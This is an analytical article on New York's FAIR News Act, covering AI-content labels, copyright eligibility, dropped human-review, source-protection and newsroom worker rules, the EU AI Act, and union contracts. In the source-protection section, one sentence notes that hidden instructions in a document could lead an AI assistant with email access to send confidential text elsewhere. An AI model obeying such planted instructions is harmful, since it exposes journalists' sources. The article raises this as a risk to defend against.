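The transcript is the easiest case, because the reporter wrote the story. Even a newspaper that printed the interview in full would have a good argument that the text has a human author, since transcription software mostly records words that people chose. In a 1991 case about a map, another federal appeals court accepted that a man could be the author even though a printer had produced the final copy, because he had given the printer detailed directions and the printer hadn't changed the substance of his work.

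An AI-generated earnings brief that no one in the newsroom reads before publication is the clearest case for a label. Writing the prompt doesn't give the newsroom a copyright in what the system writes, even if the prompt took weeks to perfect and might itself qualify for copyright. The revenue and profit figures are facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

Whether the rewritten brief needs a label depends on how much the editor changes. Correcting one figure and a comma almost certainly wouldn't create a copyright. Restructuring the brief, adding context and rewording it very likely would, and the label would then be unnecessary even if half of the AI-generated sentences remained. The Copyright Office sets no percentage and decides case by case. Short financial items are especially difficult because there are few ways to report that quarterly profit rose 4%.

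For the AI image, it is hard to decide what "the content" is. If it is the whole page, no label is necessary because a person wrote most of it. But section 1802 lists images and graphics separately from pages when it sets out where the notice must go, which suggests that a picture can be content in its own right. Treating the picture separately also makes practical sense, because a newspaper issue as a whole is eligible for copyright when its editors select and arrange the stories. If the publisher could always rely on the larger work, no AI-written article in the issue would need a label.

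A script written by a person and read by a synthetic voice probably doesn't need the label, because listeners can hear every word the person wrote. But copyright law treats a sound recording as a separate work from the words spoken in it, and here a machine made all the sound. A judge who considered only the recording might require the label. Omitting it would be odd under a bill whose findings list voice actors among the workers who need protection.

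The translation is the hardest of the six. The reporter's structure, choice of quotations and order of events survive, but the software has replaced every word. Two U.S. Copyright Office decisions about pictures show why the answer is uncertain. The office registered *Rose Enigma*, which an artist made by giving an AI system a drawing, because the drawing was still clearly visible in the output. It limited the registration to "unaltered" human work that was "separable" from the rest. It refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI system had restyled after van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the photographer had too little control over the result.

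A translated article resembles *Rose Enigma* because it keeps the author's design, but it also resembles *Suryast* because the whole surface changes. The office mentions translation in its report when discussing human work fed into an AI system, but doesn't decide whether a translation qualifies. A publisher would be much safer if a bilingual editor revised the text.

### Few labels, but more decisions

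The New York State Broadcasters Association thinks the law's practical effect "may be minimal", because nearly everything stations broadcast is eligible for copyright. That is plausible for an ordinary television newscast. People write most of the script, shoot the footage, and present and edit the program, and an AI-generated graphic doesn't remove their copyright in the rest. The prediction is weaker for a website that publishes machine-written articles all day, or for a radio station that automates both the text and the voice of its weather bulletins.

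In its article, the R Street Institute argues that newsrooms would face an unsettled question of copyright law for each article, image and broadcast segment. This overstates the burden, because an editor needs to consider copyright only if AI may have substantially created the item. An editor would not need to consider it for a council report that a journalist wrote from her own notes. The objection is more serious for items that begin as AI drafts.

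Suppose a local news site publishes 1,000 items in a month, of which reporters write 880 and AI drafts 120. Editors thoroughly rewrite 100 of the drafts, lightly edit 15 and publish five unread. Only the five unread drafts clearly need labels, so the broadcasters would be right that the visible effect is small. But someone has to sort all 120 drafts, and the 15 lightly edited ones might each require a difficult judgment, so R Street would be right about those. A site that used AI only for transcripts would have almost nothing to sort.

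An outlet could label all the doubtful items to be safe, but an editor who has reworked a draft may think the label is unfair or untrue. An outlet that omits the label risks a penalty if a court later disagrees about the copyright.

The bill doesn't specify who must prove that an item is eligible. Courts often expect a party that relies on an exemption to show that it applies. If New York's courts did so here, an outlet would want to keep its drafts and editing history, since the published text may not show what the editor changed. To prove eligibility, it might have to hand over some records that it could otherwise try to protect under the shield law. Small newsrooms that don't keep careful records would have the most trouble, even if they had done the editing.

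### Whether editing should remove the label

The exemption gives publishers a reason to pay people to rewrite AI drafts, which serves one of the bill's stated purposes, preserving "human news work". The most heavily automated publishing would still need a label. A site that only runs another newspaper's story through a chatbot adds no human expression of its own, so it has nothing to register. Fahy's fake-news site would also have nothing to register if a machine wrote its stories and nobody edited them.

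The exemption fits the bill's other concerns poorly. The findings state that AI content can be false, but copyright protects original expression, regardless of accuracy. If an editor checks every number in an AI-written earnings brief against the company's filing, finds no mistakes and publishes it unchanged, the brief needs a label, because checking facts creates no copyright. If the editor instead rewrites the brief in livelier prose without checking anything, it probably needs no label, even if the profit figure is wrong.

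Fahy defended the bill as a way for the public to know whether journalists or machines had produced the news. Under the exemption, readers could easily misunderstand a missing label, which could mean that a journalist wrote the whole story or that an editor reworked part of a machine's draft. The label would identify items with almost no human writing in them, which is useful but much narrower than what Fahy described.

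A publisher could also avoid labels cheaply. A site with 1,000 AI-written articles might hire someone to add an original opening paragraph to each. At three minutes per article, that would take 50 hours. The site could then argue that each article was a larger work with a human contribution, which it could register by disclaiming the AI-written text. A judge might reject the argument by treating that text as separate content, but section 1802 has no rule for dividing an article that way.

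## The human review and source protection rules that were dropped

Under the copyright exemption, an editor can remove the need for a label by rewriting an AI draft without checking its facts. Section 1154 of the introduced bill would have required publishers to have a person review AI-made news before publication. A separate addition to the shield law would have required news employers to protect confidential sources and material that AI could access. The sponsors removed both rules in the last days of May 2026.

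### What section 1154 required

The review rule is a single sentence in the July 2025 text from the New York State Senate. It applied to any news media content, including stories, audio and images, that generative AI created "in whole or in material part". Lawyers usually call something material if it is important enough to matter. The label rule used "substantially", which Fahy said usually means mostly, so the review rule seems to have had a lower threshold than the label rule.

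Suppose a reporter writes a 900-word story about a school budget, and 150 of those words are an AI summary of an audit. The software wrote only a sixth of the story, so on Fahy's reading the story needs no label. But if the summary contains the audit's main finding, it is probably a material part of the story, and someone would have had to review it.

The end of the sentence makes this less clear. Review had to happen before the content "may be published with the disclosure" that the label rule required, and the school budget story wouldn't carry a disclosure. A publisher could therefore have argued that only labelled items needed review. A court might have rejected that argument because it would make the lower threshold pointless, and the sponsors seem to have intended the broader rule. In February they said a person would first review "all" AI-created stories, audio and images.

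If the publisher's argument had succeeded, the copyright exemption would have limited review as well as labels. This would have mattered little when an editor's rewrite made the item eligible for copyright, since the editor would already have read it, but it would have mattered for a machine translation of a reporter's article into Spanish. If the reporter's original work were enough to make the translation eligible, the paper could have published it without a label and without having a Spanish speaker read it.

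The reviewer had to be "a human worker" with authority to "approve, deny, or modify any decision recommended or made by the automated system". The word "decision" fits software that ranks job applicants better than it fits a chatbot that drafts a story, but the natural interpretation is that the reviewer had to be able to reject or change the draft. An intern with that power would have qualified, but a copy editor who could only send comments to a manager wouldn't have.

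The sponsors' press release described the reviewer as "a human employee with editorial control". The bill was looser, since a "worker" could be a freelancer and the reviewer could be the same person who had typed the prompt.

Supporters also described the rule as broader and stricter than its text. In the packet of memos from the Writers Guild of America East, the NewsGuild of New York referred to human oversight of "any published news content", which would include stories that people wrote without AI. The Freelancers Union expected "meaningful" oversight, but section 1154 didn't contain that word or anything like it.

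### How much review was enough

Section 1154 didn't define "reviewed", so an editor who checked every number in an AI-written earnings story against the company's filing and one who only skimmed the headline could both say they had reviewed it. Publishers didn't have to keep a log or a copy of the draft. The introduced version also had no penalties, even for outlets that skipped the review.

Whether routine automated news needed human review would have depended on the type of software. The Associated Press has automated company earnings stories since 2014, originally with software that inserts figures into templates written by people. Such software isn't self-supervised, so it falls outside the bill's definition of generative AI, and its stories would have needed no review. The same stories written by a language model would have needed review. The distinction makes some sense because a template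 can repeat a wrong number but can't invent a reason for a fall in profits.

The time needed for review would have varied widely. If a sports desk used a language model to write up 40 high school games on a Friday night, an editor who spent two minutes on each story would need 80 minutes. A weather site that generated a new forecast every hour for each of 60 towns would publish 1,440 a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 12 hours of staff time a day, and editors would struggle to read that many attentively.

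Testing the system thoroughly and then checking a sample of its output would take less work, but the bill didn't allow this because it required review of the content itself before publication. Section 1154 would also in effect have banned some products, such as chatbots on newspaper websites, if their answers count as news media content. A chatbot writes a new answer for each reader, so an editor can't approve it first.

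In a March article from the R Street Institute, *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Set the Already Struggling Journalism Industry*, Purnell (2026) listed mandatory review among the requirements that would "bury newsrooms under compliance mandates". That seems right for the weather site but exaggerated for an ordinary newspaper, where an editor already reads most stories before publication. An exception for routine data reports from a tested system would have addressed much of this objection.

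### An earlier New York bill and the European alternative

An earlier New York bill would have required human review of AI-assisted content but not a label. In May 2024 Senator James Skoufis, a Democrat, introduced S.9542, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2024). It would have stopped newspapers, magazines and periodicals from publishing anything that AI had "wholly or partially produced or edited" without "significant human oversight".

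S.9542 was much blunter than section 1154. It covered AI editing as well as writing, and its definition of AI was wide enough to include many ordinary software tools. But it left out television, radio and podcasts. It didn't define "significant human oversight" or name anyone to enforce the ban. Its heading mentioned a disclosure rule, but the bill didn't contain one. According to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9542* (2024), it never left the Consumer Protection Committee. Skoufis later co-sponsored the FAIR News Act and voted for the version without a review rule.

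The European Union treats review as a substitute for the label. Article 50(4) of its AI Act requires organizations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it. An anonymous website couldn't qualify by claiming that somebody had read the article if nobody accepted responsibility for it.

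This exception covers only text. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered by AI that could falsely appear authentic. A newspaper must disclose a deepfake even if its editors examined it carefully, although the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work.

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave makers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it didn't postpone the duty on publishers. The Act can also apply to organizations outside Europe when people use an AI system's output inside the EU, so some New York publishers may have to follow the European rule whatever Hochul decides.

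Like section 1154, the AI Act doesn't specify how careful a review must be. The European Commission tried to deal with this weakness in a voluntary code of practice. The first draft, from December 2025, asked publishers relying on the exception to record who held editorial responsibility, what arrangements and staff they had for review, and which version of the text they approved and when. Such a record proves that a review took place, but not that the reviewer checked the facts.

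The differences between the designs are clearest when they are applied to a single news item. The example in the table is a short AI-written article about the earnings of a large local employer, on the assumption that the subject is a matter of public interest and the publisher accepts editorial responsibility.

| What the editor did | S.9542 | Introduced version | Passed version | EU Article 50(4) |
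|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; nobody read it | Can't publish | Can't publish | Can publish with a label | Can publish with a label |
| Checked every fact and changed nothing | Can publish if the oversight is "significant" | Can publish with a label | Can publish with a label | Can publish without a label |
| Rewrote it creatively | Can publish | Can probably publish without a label | Can probably publish without a label | Can publish without a label |

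The passed version lets a New York outlet publish AI stories that nobody has read, as long as it labels them. The outlet must still label a story that an editor has carefully checked. The European rule gives publishers a reason to pay for that checking, because text under editorial control doesn't need a label. But most professional news sites can claim such control, so their readers will rarely see a label on text, even when software wrote every word.

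The introduced version would have given readers more information than the European rule does, because a story that was checked but not changed would have kept its label. The European approach seems better for accuracy than the passed version, provided regulators ask for evidence of review. Otherwise, a publisher could drop the label after only glancing at the headline.

### Would review have caught the Sun-Times reading list?

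On 18 May 2025, seven weeks before Fahy introduced her bill, the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited Isabel Allende with a novel titled *Tidewater Dreams* and Andy Weir with *The Last Algorithm*. The authors were real, and the plot summaries sounded plausible.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced the list for King Features, a syndicate that sells material to newspapers. He admitted he had used AI and hadn't checked the results. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the section. Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, said the paper's editorial staff hadn't reviewed the section before publication.

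A rule that made a *Sun-Times* editor read the list might well have prevented the mistake. Searching for 15 titles takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, and a books editor would probably have become suspicious before finishing. But section 1154 didn't clearly require a *Sun-Times* editor to do anything. Buscaglia was a human worker who could change his own draft, so King Features could have argued that his own reading counted as the review. He could have met the rule by checking only the list's spelling and length.

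Another problem was that Section 1154 applied only to AI-made content, and the newspaper didn't know the list was AI-made. Such a rule does little good if the supplier doesn't disclose its use of AI. Requiring review of all outside material would have been a more reliable way to catch this error.

*Wired* had a similar problem the same month. It published a feature about couples who married inside video games, by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard, and later removed it after concluding that the story was probably an AI fabrication. An editor had commissioned and worked on the piece, but *Wired* said it hadn't had a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor. So someone with authority to reject the story had read it, which was all that section 1154 required.

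The technology site CNET is a better test of review when editors know that AI wrote the draft. In late 2022 it began publishing financial explainers drafted by AI, which CNET said its editors had reviewed and fact-checked. After outsiders found mistakes, CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 (53%). One article said that a $10,000 deposit at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year instead of $300.

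Some of CNET's corrections were minor, such as fixes to incomplete company names and vague wording. The audit also didn't count the errors that editors had caught before publication, so it can't show what share of AI errors an editor will find. CNET's AI system was much weaker than today's models, which make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but an editor who has read 200 correct drafts in a row may pay less attention to the next.

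All three cases suggest that how a draft is reviewed matters more than whether someone reviews it. A rule requiring someone to confirm that the people, books and quotations in an AI draft were real would have caught the invented books, and probably the *Wired* feature too. But the state would also have been telling newspapers how to edit in much more detail, which would have made the rule harder to defend under the First Amendment.

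### The source protection rule

The other dropped rule would have added subdivision (h) to section 79-h of the Civil Rights Law, requiring employers of professional journalists and newscasters to "establish safeguards to protect journalistic sources and confidential materials". It described the materials as "gathered through location tracking, surveillance or any other means" and accessible to AI technology.

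Read literally, this suggests that journalists collect their confidential material by tracking people. The drafters were probably thinking of the opposite case, where tracking data exposes a reporter's meeting with a source. Rozic's original Assembly text adds a comma before "gathered", but that doesn't clarify who does the gathering. The words "any other means" might have made the rule work anyway, since they also cover ordinary interviews and leaked documents.

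The sponsors' summary was easier to understand than the bill but didn't quite match it. The February press release from the New York State Senate said the bill would protect sources and confidential materials "from being accessed by an artificial intelligence system", which suggests keeping AI away from the material. The bill called for safeguards on material that AI can access, without saying what they should guard against. An editor following the summary might have banned AI transcription of confidential interviews, although the bill could have allowed it under a contract that stopped the supplier from keeping the recording.

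Transcription shows why some rule might be useful. A reporter who uploads an interview with a whistleblower to an outside service puts the person's voice, and perhaps their name, on another company's computers. The company may keep the file for months, let its staff inspect it or use it to train a model, depending on the contract and account settings. A hacker might steal it. An investigator might subpoena the company instead of the reporter, and it is doubtful whether the shield law would protect the company.

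Deleting the file may not protect the source. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete, as possible evidence in a copyright suit by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The order didn't cover the company's Enterprise service for large organizations, so a reporter using a personal account had less protection than one using an employer's Enterprise account. The order stopped applying to new conversations in September 2025.

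Material can also leak inside a newsroom. If an AI assistant searches every shared folder, a sports reporter who asks about a local official might see the name of an investigative colleague's source. If the assistant can also send email, someone can hide instructions in a document that cause it to send confidential text elsewhere.

The bill's wide definition of AI covered all these systems. Employers could have met the duty in fairly ordinary ways:

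- approving certain AI services and barring staff from entering confidential notes into others;
- running transcription software on the newsroom's own computers;
- keeping investigative files out of the folders that an AI assistant can search;
- negotiating contracts that forbid training on the material and require prompt deletion.

Because the rule didn't specify any of these steps, an employer might also have claimed to comply by sending one memo to staff. The rule applied only to employers, so a freelancer who used her own chatbot account would have had no duty under it, and a publisher might have argued that it owed her sources no duty either. The rule would not have given AI companies a right to refuse a subpoena. Subdivision (h) would have regulated how news companies handle their own files, while the rest of section 79-h limits what courts and officials can demand from journalists.

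The passed version does not replace this rule. Newsrooms can still adopt every safeguard on the list, and large ones with lawyers probably have the strongest reasons to. The rule might have made more difference at small outlets, where reporters often choose their own software, but only if it had specified what they had to do.

### Why the sponsors removed the rules

The sponsors were still promoting both rules in the spring. An undated New York State Assembly press release, *Fahy, Rozic, Coalition Urge Passage of NY FAIR NEWS Act*, repeats the promises about human review and source safeguards. It probably appeared between 19 March, the date on many of the union memos it mentions, and 29 May, when Rozic replaced the version of the bill it describes. In it, Tom Fontana, president of the Writers Guild of America East, said that "transparency and human oversight aren't obstacles to innovation".

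By June both rules were gone, and the sponsors didn't explain why in their public statements. The New York State Assembly's announcement of the bill's passage doesn't mention them. The Post-Journal reported that Fahy complained in the Senate debate about content without "human oversight", although her bill no longer required any. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative noted that earlier versions had included human oversight and privacy safeguards for sources, but gave no reason for the change. Anyone looking for an official explanation could compare the sponsor's memos, which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8451B* (2025) lists separately for each Senate print.

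Pressure from the news industry is a plausible cause of the cuts. The New York State Broadcasters Association called the original provisions "onerous" and said they would have had "a significant negative impact on newsroom operations". It said the legislature removed them, but didn't claim to have caused the removal. The industry still opposed the bill afterward. In early June, days after the cuts, the association and the New York News Publishers Association were among the groups that wrote to the Assembly speaker, Carl Heastie, against it.

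Legal caution may also have played a part. Purnell had warned of First Amendment litigation in March, and the sponsors called the shorter bill "legally sound" when it passed. Requiring a person to review a story before publication interferes more directly with editing than requiring a label does. Still, sponsors describe most bills in similar terms, so the phrase is weak evidence of what they were thinking in May.

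A simpler explanation may be that, with about a week of the session left, a bill with one main rule was easier to pass than a bill with five. The New York State Senate print of 28 May dropped human review, source protection and all the worker rules together, so the sponsors may not have objected to source protection in particular.

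## The worker protections that were dropped and the unions' case for the bill

The amendment that removed human review and source protection also removed two sections about newsroom staff. Section 1152 of the introduced version would have made employers tell workers how they used generative AI. Section 1155 would have restricted training AI on workers' output and using AI to take over their jobs.

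### Telling staff how AI is used

Section 1152 required news media employers to "fully disclose to workers when and how" they used generative AI to create content, including recordings and transcripts. The July 2025 text from the New York State Senate also required employers to describe each system and summarize its purpose.

The section set no deadline, so an employer could have explained a new tool after staff had already noticed it. It was also unclear how much detail employers had to give, and a single page listing the company's AI tools might have been enough. McClatchy, a newspaper chain, uses a "content scaling agent" to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). A list of tools would not tell a McClatchy reporter which of her stories the agent had rewritten or whether her name was on the results.

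### Consent before training AI on staff work

A publisher usually owns the copyright in what its staff write, so it can license their articles to an AI company without asking them. After *The Atlantic* made a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, dozens of its unionized staff signed a letter of protest, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

Section 1155 would have barred employers from authorizing AI training on a news worker's output without notice, the worker's consent and "an opportunity to bargain over appropriate remuneration". It would also have barred them from penalizing anyone who refused. It would not have covered an AI company that copied articles from the web without the publisher's permission.

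Several unions described this as a right to opt out, which is weaker than what the bill required. Suppose a magazine asks 200 writers for permission, and 120 agree, 10 refuse and 70 never reply. The magazine could license the work of 190 writers under a right to opt out, but only 120 under section 1155. The bill also didn't define "news media worker", so it is unclear whether a publisher would have had to track down former employees before licensing its archive.

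### Keeping people in their jobs and duties

City & State's *New York lawmakers want to keep AI out of news* reported at the bill's launch that it would prohibit media companies from replacing human workers with AI. The actual rule was broader, barring any use of generative AI that resulted in anyone's discharge or displacement, a cut to their wages, benefits or non-overtime hours, or the "transfer of existing duties and functions previously performed by employees or workers".

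A radio station might have three reporters who each spend five hours a week typing up interviews, and an assistant who spends another 15. The station buys AI software that does all 30 hours of typing. If the manager then cuts the assistant's hours, the station has clearly broken the rule. If the manager instead keeps everyone on full pay and has the reporters spend the saved time at council meetings, nobody loses anything, but the station has still transferred an existing duty from employees to software.

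A judge might have limited the ban on transfers to cases where a worker was worse off, but that would have made the ban largely redundant, because the bill already dealt separately with lost jobs, hours and pay. The bill had no exception for tasks that staff were glad to give up, or for changes that their union had accepted. Some transcription software might not have been covered, because it learns from recordings that people have matched with transcripts, which isn't self-supervised learning. But the drafters apparently meant to cover transcripts, since section 1152 lists them.

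The rule would also have treated old and new outlets differently. A new website that had never employed anyone to type transcripts could have automated the work, while a radio station that already employed people to do it could not.

The bill as introduced had no enforcement clause, so a dismissed worker would have had to persuade a court that the law implied a right to sue.

### Whether federal labor law would have blocked the rules

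The National Labor Relations Act governs relations between unions and most private employers. It overrides, or pre-empts, state rules on conduct that the act protects or prohibits. The Supreme Court has also held that states can't regulate matters that Congress meant to leave to bargaining and economic pressure.

States can still set minimum standards for union and non-union workers alike. In *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts require health plans to include mental health care, even though unions and employers normally bargain over benefits. In *Restaurant Law Center v. City of New York* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York upheld a city law that stops fast-food chains from firing workers without just cause. That ruling would have helped New York defend a ban on AI layoffs, including against the objection that the ban singled out one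 industry.

However, unlike the fast-food law, section 1155 had no exception for layoffs made for genuine economic reasons. Publishers could have argued that New York was taking over a decision that federal law leaves to management and bargaining. Their argument would have been stronger against the ban on transferring duties, which applied even when nobody lost pay and a union might have preferred to trade the work for a raise.

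The training rule, section 1155, was probably the part of the bill most exposed to federal pre-emption. It created its own duty to offer bargaining without specifying who would bargain. Where workers have a union, federal law requires the employer to negotiate pay with the union and generally forbids side deals with individual members.

Another clause said that AI couldn't reduce workers' rights under existing union contracts. It would have added little, because federal law governs any claim that requires a court to interpret a union contract, and such claims usually go to arbitration. The staff disclosure rule looks like an ordinary minimum standard and would probably have survived a legal challenge. The bill also had a severability clause, which directed courts to keep the remaining rules if they struck one down.

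### Who endorsed the bill

Organized support came overwhelmingly from labor. The membership figures below come from the packet of support memos that begins with the Writers Guild of America East's *Memorandum in Support*.

| Organization | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America East | Film and television writers, and staff at many New York newsrooms |
| Writers Guild of America West | More than 11,000 writers for film, television, streaming and news |
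| SAG-AFTRA | Performers and broadcast journalists |
| Directors Guild of America | Directors, including those who direct live news |
| NewsGuild-CWA | More than 27,000 workers in the United States and Canada, many of them journalists |
| NewsGuild of New York | Nearly 6,000 journalists and media workers |
| Communications Workers of America (CWA) District 1 | 145,000 workers in many industries, 65,000 of them in New York State |
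| New York State AFL-CIO | A federation of unions across the state |
| Freelancers Union | More than 750,000 independent workers nationwide |

These numbers overlap because members of the NewsGuild of New York also belong to NewsGuild-CWA, which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Adding the numbers together would exaggerate the bill's support.

The packet's cover also lists *The New York Times*, Reuters, ProPublica, CBS News and the Committee to Protect Journalists, among others. These names refer to staff unions, not employers. The memo comes from the 21-member staff union at the Committee to Protect Journalists, not from the organization itself, a well-known press freedom group whose name would carry weight in a First Amendment debate. The staff unions that gave their size range from five members at The Root to 427 at Hearst Magazines.

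Almost all the newsroom memos date from 19 March 2026. The Freelancers Union followed on 25 March and the two NewsGuild organizations on 27 April, so all of them endorsed the bill before its sponsors cut it at the end of May. Most of the newsroom memos use the same template, which highlights disclosure to workers, public disclaimers and human oversight, but only the disclaimers stayed in the bill.

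The joint union memo and the one from CWA District 1 mention the ban on replacing workers, but the template doesn't. In February the CWA had also listed job protections among the parts of the bill that matched the union's own demands. Writers Guild members at the radio station 1010 WINS also hoped for disclaimers and protections when AI in search engines uses journalists' work, but neither version of the bill would have required search engines to provide them.

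### Voluntary policies and binding contracts

The unions' main argument for a law, made by NewsGuild-CWA president Schleuss, is that newsroom AI policies are voluntary and publishers can change them at will. Schleuss, a data journalist at the *Chicago Tribune*, doesn't oppose the technology altogether. He told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that AI had been useful for organizing data and building interactive stories.

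A contract dispute at *The New York Times* is good evidence for his argument. The paper's editorial principles forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but in April 2026 its managers resisted putting that promise in a union contract, the Columbia Journalism Review found. The union also wanted a share of licensing revenue and the right to remove a byline if AI had been used without the reporter's knowledge. The dispute continued into September, when staff planned to protest outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala over AI and health care costs (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

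Many of the unions in the packet already have contracts with AI terms, which can make a policy binding. ABC News agreed in early 2025 not to lay off current employees because of generative AI. It must also give notice before introducing AI systems and meet the union twice a year to discuss them.

But most journalists have no such contract. The Columbia Journalism Review cited a 2022 Pew Research Center survey which found that about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union. Another 41% said they would join one if they could. Low union membership is a better argument for a state law than the weakness of voluntary policies alone, because a law could protect journalists who have no union to bargain for them.

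But the version that passed does little for them. It doesn't make an outlet follow its own guidelines, so a newspaper that promises to have editors check all AI text could drop the promise and still comply by adding a label.

### How the contract worked at Politico

Politico has provided the clearest test so far of a newsroom AI contract. Its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, ratified a contract in 2024 that required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

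The dispute was about two Politico products. "Live Summaries" covered the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate on the homepage, and Capitol AI Report-Builder produced reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He found that the summaries were published without human editing and that nobody corrected their factual errors. The reports contained "glaring errors" and also had no editorial review.

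Most of the published detail comes from the union. Ponsford's trade press account, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025), also attributes the findings to the PEN Guild. In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, as the NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

The contract therefore achieved more than New York's label would have, since a label alone wouldn't have stopped the unedited summaries. But the union got its remedy about 21 months after filing its first grievance in August 2024, long after readers had seen the convention coverage. The ruling also still allows Politico to introduce other AI tools if it gives notice, bargains and provides the required oversight.

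### The layoffs at Business Insider

CWA District 1 used Business Insider as its example of why workers needed the bill. In its memo, the union claims that the company simultaneously announced mass layoffs and a plan to publish stories produced by AI, but the two events were about six months apart.

Business Insider cut 21% of its staff on 29 May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, wrote in a memo that 70% of the business was sensitive to traffic and that the company had to be small enough to survive sudden drops. She also wrote that it was going "all-in on AI". But the memo, published in full in *Business Insider to cut 21% of staff* (Roush, 2025), doesn't announce any AI-written stories.

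In October, Business Insider's union discovered an author page for "Business Insider AI" and objected to AI writing about the staff's core subjects, according to Roush (2025) in *Business Insider union slams AI effort*. In December, the company began a month-long trial in which a customized chatbot drafted a few quick news stories a day from selected archive articles. Jamie Heller, the editor in chief, told staff that an editor would edit the stories and that they would carry an AI byline and a disclosure (Roush, 2025). They included politics briefs and the latest Powerball jackpot, and Heller defended them in TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, saying that more reporting wouldn't add much to them.

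The union saw the trial as a replacement for its members, who had lost 26% of their jobs in the May layoffs. It said non-union managers would edit the stories and that it was ready to file a grievance, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *Business Insider Rally* (2025).

Section 1155 would have applied more clearly to the trial than to the layoffs. Staff had written quick news stories before, so giving that work to a chatbot would probably have been a forbidden transfer of duties even if no one had lost their job. The layoffs would have been much harder to challenge, because the company could have blamed them on traffic. The training rule might not have applied. Heller wrote that the company had "trained" the chatbot on its archive, but customizing a chatbot this way often means giving it documents to consult without changing the underlying model.

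Business Insider cut staff again on 2 December 2026, this time by about 25%. Its new chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that search and social platforms were sending less reliable traffic and that AI was answering more questions directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*). AI may well have led to these layoffs, but through other companies' products. Section 1155 didn't specify whose use of AI it meant, so read literally it could have covered them. A court would probably have limited it to the employer's own use, since a publisher can't control what a search engine does.

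Union members told Baesler that the cuts were illegal because the company was negotiating its second contract with them. He answered that he was reorganizing the whole company and hadn't targeted any specific team or role (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider union says layoffs are illegal*). The members' claim probably relies on the federal rule that an employer generally can't change working conditions on its own during negotiations. A ruling would depend partly on what the first contract allowed.

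### When a contract bans replacement but jobs still go

A ban on replacing staff with AI may do little to protect jobs in a shrinking business. In July 2026, McClatchy's newspapers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract with such a ban. In September, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026). The *Idaho Statesman* lost ten of its 22 union members.

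Bryan Clark, one of the ten, said the union would go to arbitration if the company used AI to do their work. That might succeed, but the union would first have to find out that the company was doing so. The *Sacramento Bee* contract bars AI from leading "directly" to layoffs, a word that reporter Ariane Lange pointed out leaves the company a lot of leeway. Section 1155 didn't contain that word, so a worker in New York might have had an easier case, but she would still have had to show that AI, rather than a fall in revenue, had caused the layoff.

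Contracts may also protect only some jobs. The *Seattle Times* has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. Its union picketed in September because copy editors, photographers and others had no similar guarantee, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026). The ban in section 1155 would have covered all of them.

### What employers said

The state broadcasters called the original provisions "onerous," which could refer to the job rules as easily as to human review. News managers have been more specific when resisting similar terms in union contracts. Danielle Rhoades Ha, a spokesperson for *The New York Times*, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the paper favors safeguards but wants the flexibility to change them as the technology develops. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, said it was too soon to know what AI tools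 would become, so a news organization should hesitate to make commitments in a multiyear contract. ProPublica's staff had held a one-day strike that month, partly over AI.

The flexibility argument is fairly weak against a duty to tell staff which tools the company uses, since an employer can update the notice whenever it changes a tool. It is much stronger against a permanent ban on transferring duties, because only the legislature could have revised section 1155, while a union and a publisher can revise a bad contract term when the contract expires.

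Some opponents of the bill also prefer bargaining to legislation. Rottman of the Reporters Committee, who objects to the label on free-speech grounds, suggested in his interview with the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that advocates should work to keep the state from interfering with collective bargaining. This approach would avoid the constitutional problem but leave out the large majority of journalists, who have no union.

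### Why the unions backed the shorter bill

After the legislature passed only the labeling requirement, the unions still urged Hochul to sign the bill. The NewsGuild of New York treated it as a first step. Tom Fontana, president of the Writers Guild of America East, said it would mitigate "one of the risks posed by AI". In the June press release from the sponsors and the union coalition, Elle Toussi of the Freelancers Union gave the most direct explanation of how a label could help workers, saying that companies shouldn't be able to replace freelancers with AI "away from the public eye". On this view, a publisher that has to disclose its use of AI may be less willing to replace people, provided readers care.

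Other statements hardly changed after the cuts. In June, Rebecca Damon of SAG-AFTRA called the bill a "meaningful, enforceable protection for both journalists and consumers." TheWrap's *WGA, SAG-AFTRA, NewsGuild and DGA Endorse New York State Legislation* (2026) had quoted her using the same words in February, before the bill lost its worker rules and gained an enforcement clause.

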